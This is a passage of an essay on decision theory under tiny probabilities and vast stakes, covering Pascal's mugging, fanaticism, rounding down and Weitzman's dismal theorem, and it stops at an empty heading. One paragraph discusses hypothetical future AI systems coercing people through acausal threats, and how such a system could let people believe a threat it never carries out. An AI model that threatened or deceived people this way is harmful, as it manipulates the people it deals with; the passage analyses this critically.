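Munthe thinks the missing limit is especially serious for existential risks, by which he means vague possibilities of an extremely bad and often irreversible outcome. Almost every decision involves what he calls a knowledge gap, and someone has to decide how long to spend closing it. For ordinary risks, institutions can settle this by convention. A drug regulator asks for a certain kind of evidence and then decides, without having to prove that its standard is exactly right. But if the possible harm is the end of humanity, more research always seems justified, so each such risk would absorb all available resources.

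Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager and asks why people who worry about existential risks do not all go to church. He discusses three replies by the mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström says that different religions make incompatible demands, so the wager supports no particular act. Munthe answers that we can also imagine many routes to extinction, and the same reasoning could justify spending the whole budget on any one of them. Häggström also says that the evidence for religious doctrines is much poorer than the evidence for existential risks, but Munthe regards any cut-off for evidence as arbitrary unless someone can justify it. Finally, Häggström says that he recommends only a moderate amount of research, and Munthe asks what justifies the moderation if the stakes are as high as Häggström says.

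The competition between existential risks is easier to resolve than Munthe suggests. Suppose that a billion dollars would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million if spent on asteroids, and by ten in a million if spent on preventing pandemics. The harm is the same in both cases, so only the reductions in probability matter, and pandemics should come first. As the best projects are completed, each further billion spent on pandemics will achieve less, and at some point asteroids will become the better choice. But this comparison only helps us divide a budget for existential risks. Munthe's challenge remains when we decide how much to take from schools and hospitals.

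His own answer begins with the price of precaution, which includes the direct cost of research, any risks the research creates and the benefits people lose while they wait. In earlier work he had considered giving harms more weight as they become larger, but that would make the black hole stronger. He prefers to use an option that is "good enough" to limit the price. Suppose the choices run from using a technology at once, through longer and longer studies, to never using it, and a moderate study is good enough. Doing less would then be irresponsible, and doing more would be hard to justify. The acceptable price also depends on what people already have. If a serious disease has no treatment, patients should not wait long for more evidence about a new treatment, but they can wait longer if a decent one already exists.

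Munthe rejects defining "good enough" as a compromise among the options in each decision. If people already lived to 300 and a risky technology might extend that to 400, every option would be more than good enough. If they lived to 30 and could hope only for 40 or 50, none would be good enough. With extinction at stake, a compromise would also shift towards spending everything. He therefore wants a fixed standard, but admits nobody has yet worked one out.

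His second proposal, a practical one he finds slightly more promising, is that governments should decide in advance when work on an existential risk will end or be reviewed. People hesitate to start large projects with vague aims, and once they have started, they find reasons to continue. The limits can be somewhat arbitrary, because their purpose is to get reasonable precautions started and keep them from growing indefinitely. For example, a government could fund a search for dangerous asteroids for ten years and then decide whether to continue. Munthe's argument supports setting a limit, but it doesn't determine how long that limit should be.

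## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes (from 2007)

Munthe's deadline would stop a government from spending endlessly on remote dangers, but a person who maximises expected value has no such limit. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, described how a stranger could exploit such a person. He called the puzzle Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a short dialogue in 2009.

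In one version, an unarmed man asks a passer-by for $5. He says that he comes from another dimension and will use the money to save N lives there, where N is 10^(10^(10^10)). She thinks he is lying. But if p is the probability that he is telling the truth, paying him saves an expected p × N lives, so she should pay unless p is almost unimaginably small. Many objections to Pascal's wager concern its infinite prize, so they do not apply to the mugger's finite offer.

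She could answer that p shrinks as N grows, which is probably true, but there is a limit to how small she can make it. Suppose the man opened a portal and took her travelling through other dimensions for several days. At some point she would presumably find his story more likely than the theory that particles in empty space had come together by chance to form her brain, with all these experiences in it. On rough physical estimates, the probability of such an accident is greater than 1 in 10^(10^66). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, his story could end up more likely than the accident only if it was at least as probable before the trip. So p is more than 1 in 10^(10^66). N is so large that dividing it by 10^(10^66) removes only a tiny fraction of its digits, so p × N is still enormous. She can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that no such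 journey would persuade her.

### When almost equal is not enough

The white-noise argument is another reply. If she gives the $5 to a malaria charity instead, it might save a child who grows up to discover a way into other dimensions and rescues the same N lives. Both stories need a long chain of unlikely events, and the mugger's is not obviously more probable. If paying and not paying are equally likely to bring about the vast outcome, that outcome gives her no reason to prefer either, and she can choose by the foreseeable effects.

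This reply does not justify ignoring every small chance of a large benefit. A child saved from malaria might also grow up to prevent human extinction, but money spent on tracking asteroids is more likely to prevent it, because fewer unlikely things have to happen.

For the reply to work, the probabilities must also match much more closely than they did for Greaves's moving hand. Suppose the charity would save one life for certain. The table shows the largest difference in probability, in the mugger's favour, that saving this life can offset.

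| Lives at stake in the remote outcome | Largest difference in probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| N | 1 in N |
| No limit | None |

If a hurricane kills 10,000 people and helping someone across the road raises the probability of one by a trillionth of a trillionth, the expected loss is 10⁻²⁰ of a life, which is too small to consider. When the stakes have a limit, the probabilities of causing and preventing a disaster only have to be nearly equal for the difference to be negligible.

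Now suppose that the mugger's chance of saving N lives is 1 in 10^(10^10), while the charity's chance is 1 in 10^(10^10) + 1. The two probabilities agree to billions of decimal places, and the difference between them is about 1 divided by a 1 followed by 20 billion zeros. But N has 10^(10^10) zeros, and multiplying it by that difference removes only 20 billion of them, so paying the mugger is still better by an enormous margin. If the stakes have no limit, the two options cancel out only when their probabilities are exactly equal.

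The two acts must also be equally likely to bring about each of infinitely many outlandish possibilities. Even if both are equally likely to open a portal, one may be slightly more likely to please a genie who can make the universe as good as he likes. A single difference in probability can determine the choice between the acts if the stakes are high enough.

There is no guarantee that the mismatches will always favour acts that already look good, as a defender of ordinary judgement might claim. Perhaps a visitor from another dimension is more likely to reward people who fight malaria than people who spread it. This is plausible for some imagined visitors, but it may not hold for all of them. If it fails for the possibilities with the highest stakes, a person who maximises expected value will spend her life trying to please imagined visitors.

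### Threats and the people who yield to them

Users of the forum LessWrong have had a similar dispute about threats from hypothetical future AI systems. Some argue that such threats cancel out, because for any system that might punish people for ignoring its wishes, another might punish them for obeying. Others answer that the opposite threats are not equally likely, since some demands are easier to anticipate than others. A further reply does not require comparing likelihoods, because threats, unlike hurricanes, depend on how people respond. Yielding to an imagined threat gives others a reason to make threats, so people can remove that reason by ignoring such threats.

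The forum post *Worrying less about acausal extortion* gives strong reasons for not acting on these threats. Carrying out a threat would use resources and gain nothing, because it could not change what people had already done. Even under decision theories that allow agents who can predict each other in detail to bargain, a system would do better to let people believe the threat and then not carry it out. To rule that out, a person would have to know the system's reasoning extremely well, and nobody does. The post quotes Yudkowsky's 2014 statement that no one on Earth, including him, knows enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. These reasons hold even if opposite threats are not equally likely. The post advises people who find the subject distressing to turn to something else, look after their sleep and health, and talk to a friend or therapist.

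### Perfect symmetry without an average of zero

Even when every remote gain has an equally likely loss of the same size, the expected value may not be zero. Imagine a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall. Someone spins it, and it stops at a random angle facing the wall. Let x be the position of the spot of light in metres, measured from the point on the wall nearest the lamp, with positive numbers to the right and negative numbers to the left. Then x follows the Cauchy distribution, whose density is

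1 / [π(1 + x²)]

The spot is as likely to land 5 metres to the right as 5 metres to the left, and the same is true of every other distance. Yet x has no average. Positions ten times as far away are only about ten times as rare, so they never become negligible. Counting positions up to a distance a, the right-hand side contributes

ln(1 + a²) / 2π

to the average. This grows without limit as a increases, and the left-hand side contributes the same amount with a minus sign. The total is ∞ − ∞, the undefined sum that two opposite gods produced in Pascal's wager, although here every distance is finite.

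Someone who stops counting at the same distance on both sides gets zero. If she counts twice as far to the right as to the left, she gets about 0.22, however far she goes. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the average position over a million spins varies as widely as the position after a single spin.

If the value of an act's remote effects follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, good and bad effects of the same size are equally likely, but the act has no expected value. It can sometimes still be compared with another act. Suppose that A and B have the same Cauchy-distributed remote effects, and that A also saves one life for certain. For every level of value, A then has a higher chance of reaching at least that level. Decision theorists say that A stochastically dominates B, and nearly all of them agree that A is better. The foreseeable life can therefore decide which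 act is better because the two acts have identical remote prospects, not because those prospects add up to zero.

The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, shows how the order of addition can change a gamble's calculated expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, she wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even.

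| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In this order, the contributions add up to about 0.69. If she takes one gain and then two losses each time, the same contributions add up to about 0.35, and if she takes two gains for every loss, they add up to about 1.04. Other orders can produce any total. It may seem natural to count in the order of the tosses, but the remote consequences of an ordinary act have no natural order in which to count them.

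Ordinary acts may have this problem too. In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved that, under certain conditions, the expected utility of every act is undefined. His proof assumes that utility, a number that measures how much someone values an outcome, has no limit and depends only on what the person will perceive. It also assumes that the person gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could describe.

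This happens because a short description can stand for a vast number. The expression for N fits on less than a line, and slightly longer expressions can describe far larger numbers. If people assign a hypothesis a lower probability only because its description is longer, the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. As they consider more possibilities, the running total of an act's expected utility keeps swinging between large positive and negative values and never settles.

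De Blanc's theorem does not cover people who care about things they will never perceive, such as the welfare of strangers. But similar trouble arises for anyone who places no limit on value and assigns even a tiny probability to starting a game like the Pasadena game. One proposed remedy is to lower a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of lives that would depend on one person if it were true. This would limit the expected benefit of paying the mugger, but it needs some justification besides the wish to avoid paying him.

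### The devil's deals

The puzzle can arise without undefined sums or doubts about a stranger's honesty. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a woman on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

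Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory favours giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger one. A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability. The third kind of theory denies that A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C.

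Recklessness is almost the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, getting some larger finite good with that probability is better than getting the first for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept this view.

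### The cost of limiting value

The mugger's argument loses its force if value has a limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a billion lives, his offer is worth less than one life once its probability falls below one in a billion. The expected value of every act is then finite too, and remote risks can again be ignored if they nearly cancel.

But such a theory is timid. Kosonen's examples of the lollipops and humanity's forgotten past illustrate some of the consequences, and Beckstead and Thomas add others. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life bring someone very close to the upper limit, and she can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because the extra happy years add almost no value, the theory can imply that she should choose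 the first toss to avoid the extra second of misery.

Timidity also conflicts with a series of apparently obvious improvements. A machine has a 10 percent chance of starting, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, but in 1 percent of the cases where it starts, a fault reduces the number to 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After a thousand such redesigns, the machine saves 10^1003 lives with a probability of 9.9 percent and otherwise nobody. Each redesign saves ten times as many lives in nearly every case where the machine starts, and at worst saves one fewer. But a timid theory may rank the original machine at least as high as the last one, so anyone who accepts the theory has to deny that every redesign is an improvement.

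If losses have a limit too, the theory favours extreme risks when the possible outcomes are very bad. People would sometimes have to accept a vastly longer period of suffering in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of it happening. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on harm even less believable than limits on good, because another year of torment does not seem to matter less after many years of it.

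### Distant galaxies and the case for fanaticism

The strongest argument against timidity concerns places that nobody can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain a billion happy lives if a certain event, with probability p, happens. People here can choose between two projects. The first creates a trillion billion lives if the same event happens. The second creates a billion lives if a different event happens, and that event is less than a trillionth as likely. The first project is clearly better, since it offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability.

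When the distant galaxy is included, the first project leads to slightly more than a trillion billion lives with probability p, and the second leads to a billion lives with a slightly higher probability. Beckstead and Thomas point out that for some such numbers, a timid theory does not rank the first project higher. Its ranking therefore depends on lives in another galaxy that the choice cannot affect.

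One could avoid this by adopting separability, the principle that the ranking of two local prospects doesn't depend on what is happening far away. Together with the judgement that a much higher chance of many more lives is better, separability implies fanaticism. But Russell uses an older result by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues to show that separability cannot be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters.

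His example is a version of the St Petersburg game, a puzzle from 1713. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n, and also tosses a separate bonus coin. Three lotteries create the following numbers of happy lives.

| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 2ⁿ |

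W gives 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. X and Y each give one life fewer than W at each of these probabilities (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W stochastically dominates both. Separability then implies that W here and another W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But both combinations produce the same number of lives however the coins land.

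Limiting separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction, and the argument for fanaticism still works. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept the limited principle and reject the general one. If distant events can matter in the case of W, X and Y, the feeling that they never matter is unreliable. He also shows that one can keep separability in full by denying that lives can be moved between galaxies without affecting their total value. With modest further assumptions, fanaticism is then false.

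Hayden Wilkinson gave a related argument in 2022. Someone who rejects fanaticism will face cases where a risky option seems no better than a safe one, whatever happened in the distant past. But if she is uncertain about how much good and bad the ancient Indus Valley contained, adding this uncertainty to both options can make the risky one stochastically dominate, so she should choose it. Yet she already knows that if she spent years studying the valley's history, she would conclude that the risky option was no better than the safe one. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

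The argument assumes that if one option would not be better than another no matter what someone learned, it is not better now. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so Wilkinson's premises contradict each other. The conflict arises because fanaticism makes some gambles better than every one of their possible results. If two such gambles are independent and the second has slightly better payoffs, the second is better. But every result it could have is worse than the first gamble, so the assumption implies that the second is not better. Russell finds all the remaining positions strange and does not say which is right.

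Accepting fanaticism also revives Pascal's wager. If even a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must be at least as attractive. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who can either build a finite utopia or keep searching for infinite value. Fanatics would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as success became less likely.

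### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines this proposal. A person who ignores chances below one in a billion can turn down most muggers and avoid the fanatic's long shots, while still maximising expected value in her other decisions.

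But the threshold can make a group ignore a danger that its members could probably prevent by acting together. In a case from Richard Chappell and Kosonen, an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. People can build a billion missiles at moderate cost, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Together the missiles have about a 63 percent chance of success. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody builds a missile. The rule also gives no one a reason to prefer a free missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of success to one with half that chance, because it treats both chances as zero.

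The rule of ignoring tiny probabilities also depends on how finely people describe outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but every exact way of spending those years has a tiny probability, so a person who described each one separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the most extreme results at each end of a gamble, except to break ties. Under their version, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is still no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

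Everyday precautions suggest that any threshold should be low. Airline pilots practise for an engine failure just after take-off, although such failures cause fewer than one fatal crash per million flights. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to threaten humanity, although the chance of a collision in any century is about one in a million or less. One in a million is therefore a reasonable benchmark. Risks at least that likely deserve an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits rather than dismissal as a Pascal's mugging, though this does not mean that people may ignore all smaller risks.

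Repetition can also turn small risks into large ones. Suppose that crossing a road without looking adds an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this every day for 50 years would have about a 14 percent chance of being injured. If she considered each crossing separately and ignored any risk below one in 100,000, she would never have a reason to look.

Rethink Priorities gives a better reason for rounding down: people often do not know what the tiny probabilities are. A ruler marked in centimetres cannot distinguish a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide, and most evidence cannot distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in two billion. The philosopher Bradley Monton applies this to a mugger who promises a billion dollars tomorrow in return for a wallet. If the victim refuses, a second mugger might offer two billion. Whether she should hand over her wallet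 depends on how her chance of getting the first sum by agreeing compares with her chance of getting the second by refusing. Her evidence is not precise enough to compare them, so Monton concludes that she should ignore both.

This defence distinguishes the mugger from a lottery with known odds or an asteroid whose path astronomers can calculate. A one-in-a-trillion probability may deserve attention if it comes from a well-tested model, but if someone made it up, the true figure might be thousands of times larger or smaller.

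However, poor evidence does not always justify rounding down. Suppose people know only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and one in 900 million. If they treat it as zero, they could lose the Earth, whereas overestimating it would waste a missile. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may use a figure from the higher end of the range because the first mistake is so much worse. If terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth, either mistake could be serious, and ignoring all the tiny probabilities becomes more reasonable. An asymmetric downside can therefore be a reason not to round down, but only after people have looked for equally serious dangers on the other side.

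### Vast goods as well as vast harms

Fanaticism does not by itself favour caution. Russell distinguishes a positive version, about tiny chances of vast goods, from a negative version, under which people should accept a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large loss. Someone who accepts both has reason to pursue very unlikely triumphs as well as to avoid very unlikely disasters. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying 10²⁰ lives and an equal chance of creating 10²¹ equally valuable ones. The expected loss is 100 million lives and the expected gain is a billion, so a fanatic who maximises expected value should go ahead with the technology.

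Some well-known arguments for caution depend on how much good the future could contain. Bostrom counts the happy people who could live if humanity settled the stars. By one of his estimates, reducing the risk of human extinction by one part in 10²⁴ would therefore do more good than saving 100,000 lives. But stakes this large can also favour a dangerous gamble, as in the earlier example of a future with a very high ceiling.

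A person can accept the negative version without the positive one if value has a ceiling but no floor. Russell gives a formula with this property, in which the utility of n happy lives is

U(n) = −1/2ⁿ

The first four values, from n = 0, are −1, −1/2, −1/4 and −1/8. Each further life adds less, and utility never rises above zero, so no chance of a larger population can justify every sacrifice. The formula is also attractive because, if a fixed number of happy lives exists elsewhere, every utility shrinks in the same proportion and the ranking of the options stays the same.

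Russell shows that keeping this feature for unhappy lives, which count as negative values of n, requires utility to have no lower limit. With the same formula, one unhappy life has a utility of −2, two have −4 and three have −8, so each additional life doubles the harm. Ten have a utility of −1,024, and thirty have about −1.07 billion. A person with these values has a general reason for caution, but she must also prefer the certainty of ten unhappy lives to a one-in-a-million chance of thirty.

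## Unlimited losses and ruin (from 2008)

Russell's formula makes a person cautious because of how she values outcomes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) bases a different argument for caution on the probabilities. It points out that an estimated risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. If the estimate is close to zero and the reasoning is wrong, the true risk can hardly be much lower but may be far higher.

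### Estimates close to zero

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The first term cannot be negative, so

P(X) ≥ P(X given not A) × P(not A)

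If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the risk is at least one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues set both chances at 1 in 1,000 and get just over one in a million.

They consider 1 in 1,000 an optimistic estimate of how often papers are flawed. They cite a study of biomedical papers which found that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting. The mistake may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of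 one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the report can make that estimate too high by at most one in a billion, but it can make it too low by much more. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or one in a million, its average is one in two million, 500 times the estimate. For estimates in the middle of the range, Ord and colleagues accept the white-noise argument that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than reported.

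But the same reasoning applies to remote benefits. If a report gave an experiment a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a discovery that saves humanity, that figure would probably be too low as well. So the argument shows that people should be slow to call a tiny probability negligible, but not that remote harms outweigh remote benefits. Ord and colleagues make a similar concession about dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to end in disaster than holding on to it, much like moving a hand in Greaves's example.

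Particle colliders are a harder case, because physicists have described ways in which one might destroy the Earth, and leaving it switched off would avoid that risk. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York would turn the planet into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. It did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, anyone asking about the risk would live on one that had survived. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

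Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable loss to assess the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15 percent. They think it would be overconfident to assume the chance is that low without an argument.

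This last probability is the weak point in their method, as they partly admit. Nobody knows how to estimate it. Most mistakes in a safety report would leave the collider as harmless as before, and if the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the correction would be negligible.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. The main report on black holes at the Geneva collider gave three arguments for their safety: first, that they would evaporate; second, that a stable one could be dangerous only if it shed its electric charge quickly, which is unlikely; and third, that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million.

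### The dismal theorem

Ord and colleagues assume a finite loss. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman combined doubts about probabilities with an unlimited loss in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), a paper on how much society should give up to prevent global warming. Averaging 22 studies, he found a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by more than 7°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils would release, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and his argument depends on that uncertainty, not on the exact numbers.

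It also depends on how people value consumption, meaning everything they use and enjoy. Economists often use the formula

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where C is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. When γ is 1, they use the natural logarithm of C instead. The table takes present consumption as 1.

| Consumption | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 4.6 | 20 |
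| 10 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/10 | −10 | −2.3 | 0.63 |
| 1/100 | −100 | −4.6 | 0.2 |

Utility has an upper limit of zero and no lower limit when γ is above 1, and the reverse when γ is below 1. An even chance of multiplying or dividing consumption by ten lowers average utility from −1 to about −5 if γ is 2, leaves it unchanged if γ is 1, and raises it from 2 to about 3.5 if γ is ½.

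Weitzman considers consumption about two centuries from now and measures changes in it by their logarithm, so that every tenfold fall counts as an equal step. If these changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and people know its spread, the probability of a fall shrinks so quickly with its size that the expected loss is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited observations, which include few or no catastrophes. When they average over all the spreads that could be correct, they get a distribution with a fat tail.

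In this distribution, doubling the number of tenfold falls divides their probability density by a roughly fixed number, which is larger when people know more. If that number is about 1,000, twenty tenfold falls are about 1,000 times rarer than ten, but when γ is 2 they are ten billion times worse. Further into the tail, the harm always grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected loss finite.

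Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He stated it for expected marginal utility, which measures how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. This amount is infinite for every γ above zero, because an extra unit becomes more and more valuable as consumption approaches zero.

The expected loss depends on γ. If γ is below 1, even total ruin reduces utility by only a finite amount, while the equally fat upper tail adds an infinite amount, so expected utility is plus infinity instead of minus infinity. If γ is 1, the two tails balance and expected utility is finite, provided people have enough data. Fat tails on both sides therefore support caution only with a further assumption about value. Weitzman used a γ of 2, which he considered a plausible reading of many empirical studies. Someone who thinks γ is below 1 could still argue for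 caution on the grounds that consumption has a physical maximum, which would cut off the upper tail.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Weitzman made the largest possible loss finite by putting a floor under consumption, at the level where people die, and he did not recommend spending everything on the climate. He calculated the floor from the value of a statistical life, a measure of how much consumption people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. He put this value at about 100 times yearly consumption for an individual, which gives a floor of about 1 percent of present consumption if γ is 2. He thought the corresponding value for civilisation, or for life on Earth, would be much higher.

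Let λ be that figure and q the probability of the catastrophe. If γ is 2, people should be willing to give up this share of their consumption to prevent it:

qλ / (1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's example, the risk is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, which makes the share 83 percent. If λ is 100, the share is 33 percent, and if λ is 10,000, it is 98 percent. The sum is no longer infinite, but the answer depends on a number that nobody can measure. Weitzman considered this the practical lesson of the theorem and called it a "generalized precautionary principle", though he admitted that he did not know how much caution it required.

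Robert Pindyck thinks it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to have infinite value. A starving person values more food very highly, but not infinitely. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming. Both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and 1 in 60 with the fat tail. He assumes that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising beyond some level of warming. With γ at 2, his formulas give the following expected values for an extra unit, where 1 is its value without warming.

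| Warming beyond which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

With a limit at 10°C, where consumption has fallen by 91 percent, the shape of the tail makes almost no difference. With a limit at 8°C, the thin tail gives more reason to act than the fat one, because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. So a fat tail does not by itself justify extreme caution. But the table supports Weitzman's point about sensitivity, since moving the limit from 10°C to 20°C raises the fat-tailed result by more than half.

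William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that few situations meet the theorem's conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus also objects to averaging the upper limits of separate studies, because combining their evidence would usually give a narrower range. From ancient ice he derives a maximum of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail of the warming distribution. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that even if warming has a limit, nobody knows how much damage the highest temperatures would do.

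Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The frequency of collapses fell quickly enough with size that, on a mid-range estimate, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, higher than economists usually find. In his sample of the very worst collapses, the threshold is about 3.4. These figures are some evidence against a very fat tail, but they come from countries that could trade with their neighbours and receive aid from them, which a ruined world could not do. Also, 57 years without a global catastrophe is little evidence of how likely one is.

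He also objects that the theorem includes no policies. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, the danger from them would be the same whatever people did (a symmetry between acts), so it would give them no reason to choose one policy over another.

Several economists added that an infinite value for the first extra unit doesn't mean people should give up everything. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, confirms that if people could send consumption to the future with certainty, they should send less than all they have, because once a small reserve is safe, consumption can no longer fall to zero. But he doubts that anyone can guarantee such a reserve, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe remains possible under many policies. He therefore extends the theorem to policies that only change the probabilities. In one version,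 damage grows with the square of the temperature, and the probability density of extreme temperatures falls with the square. Expected welfare is then infinitely bad whenever γ is above 1.5, unless the policy makes the tail thinner.

Millner finds only the objection about utility convincing. A utility function with a suitable limit removes the infinity, but someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. He adds that surveys of individuals may not settle that question, because even if each person places a limit on how bad an outcome can be, some ways of combining their preferences let the most risk-averse people dominate the total and give society an unlimited loss.

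In 2011 Weitzman wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its particulars. That position is reasonable if the main idea is that extreme outcomes deserve attention in cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus and Pindyck accept this idea, but not the claim that the tail must determine policy.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that an infinite loss would make the theorem useless for the same reasons that infinite heaven and hell caused trouble for Pascal. A government that decides to burn as much fossil fuel as possible might cause runaway warming, but it might also provoke voters into electing a Green government that prevents the warming. Cutting emissions might end in disaster too, as in Manson's story of economic collapse and nuclear war. If ruin is infinitely bad, every policy has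 an infinite expected loss, so they all tie.

Rendall's solution is to treat the loss as enormous but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and they favour cutting emissions. He also defends Weitzman's advice to give pessimistic theories more weight than their credibility alone would justify. Suppose it costs $200 a year to insure a $500,000 house against burning down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of such a fire at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the owner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first is right. The expected payout is $30 + $200 = $230 a year, so she should buy the insurance even though she thinks it is probably a bad deal.

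Assuming a finite loss does not fully restore the white-noise argument. Rendall discusses Jon Elster's suggestion that television signals might attract visitors from space, who could destroy the Earth or save it. He thinks the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that the question of whether to broadcast is less absurd than it sounds. That conclusion relies heavily on what he calls "a vague hunch". If the evidence cannot show which chance is larger, the fact that they probably differ is no reason to stop broadcasting.

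### Small risks that add up

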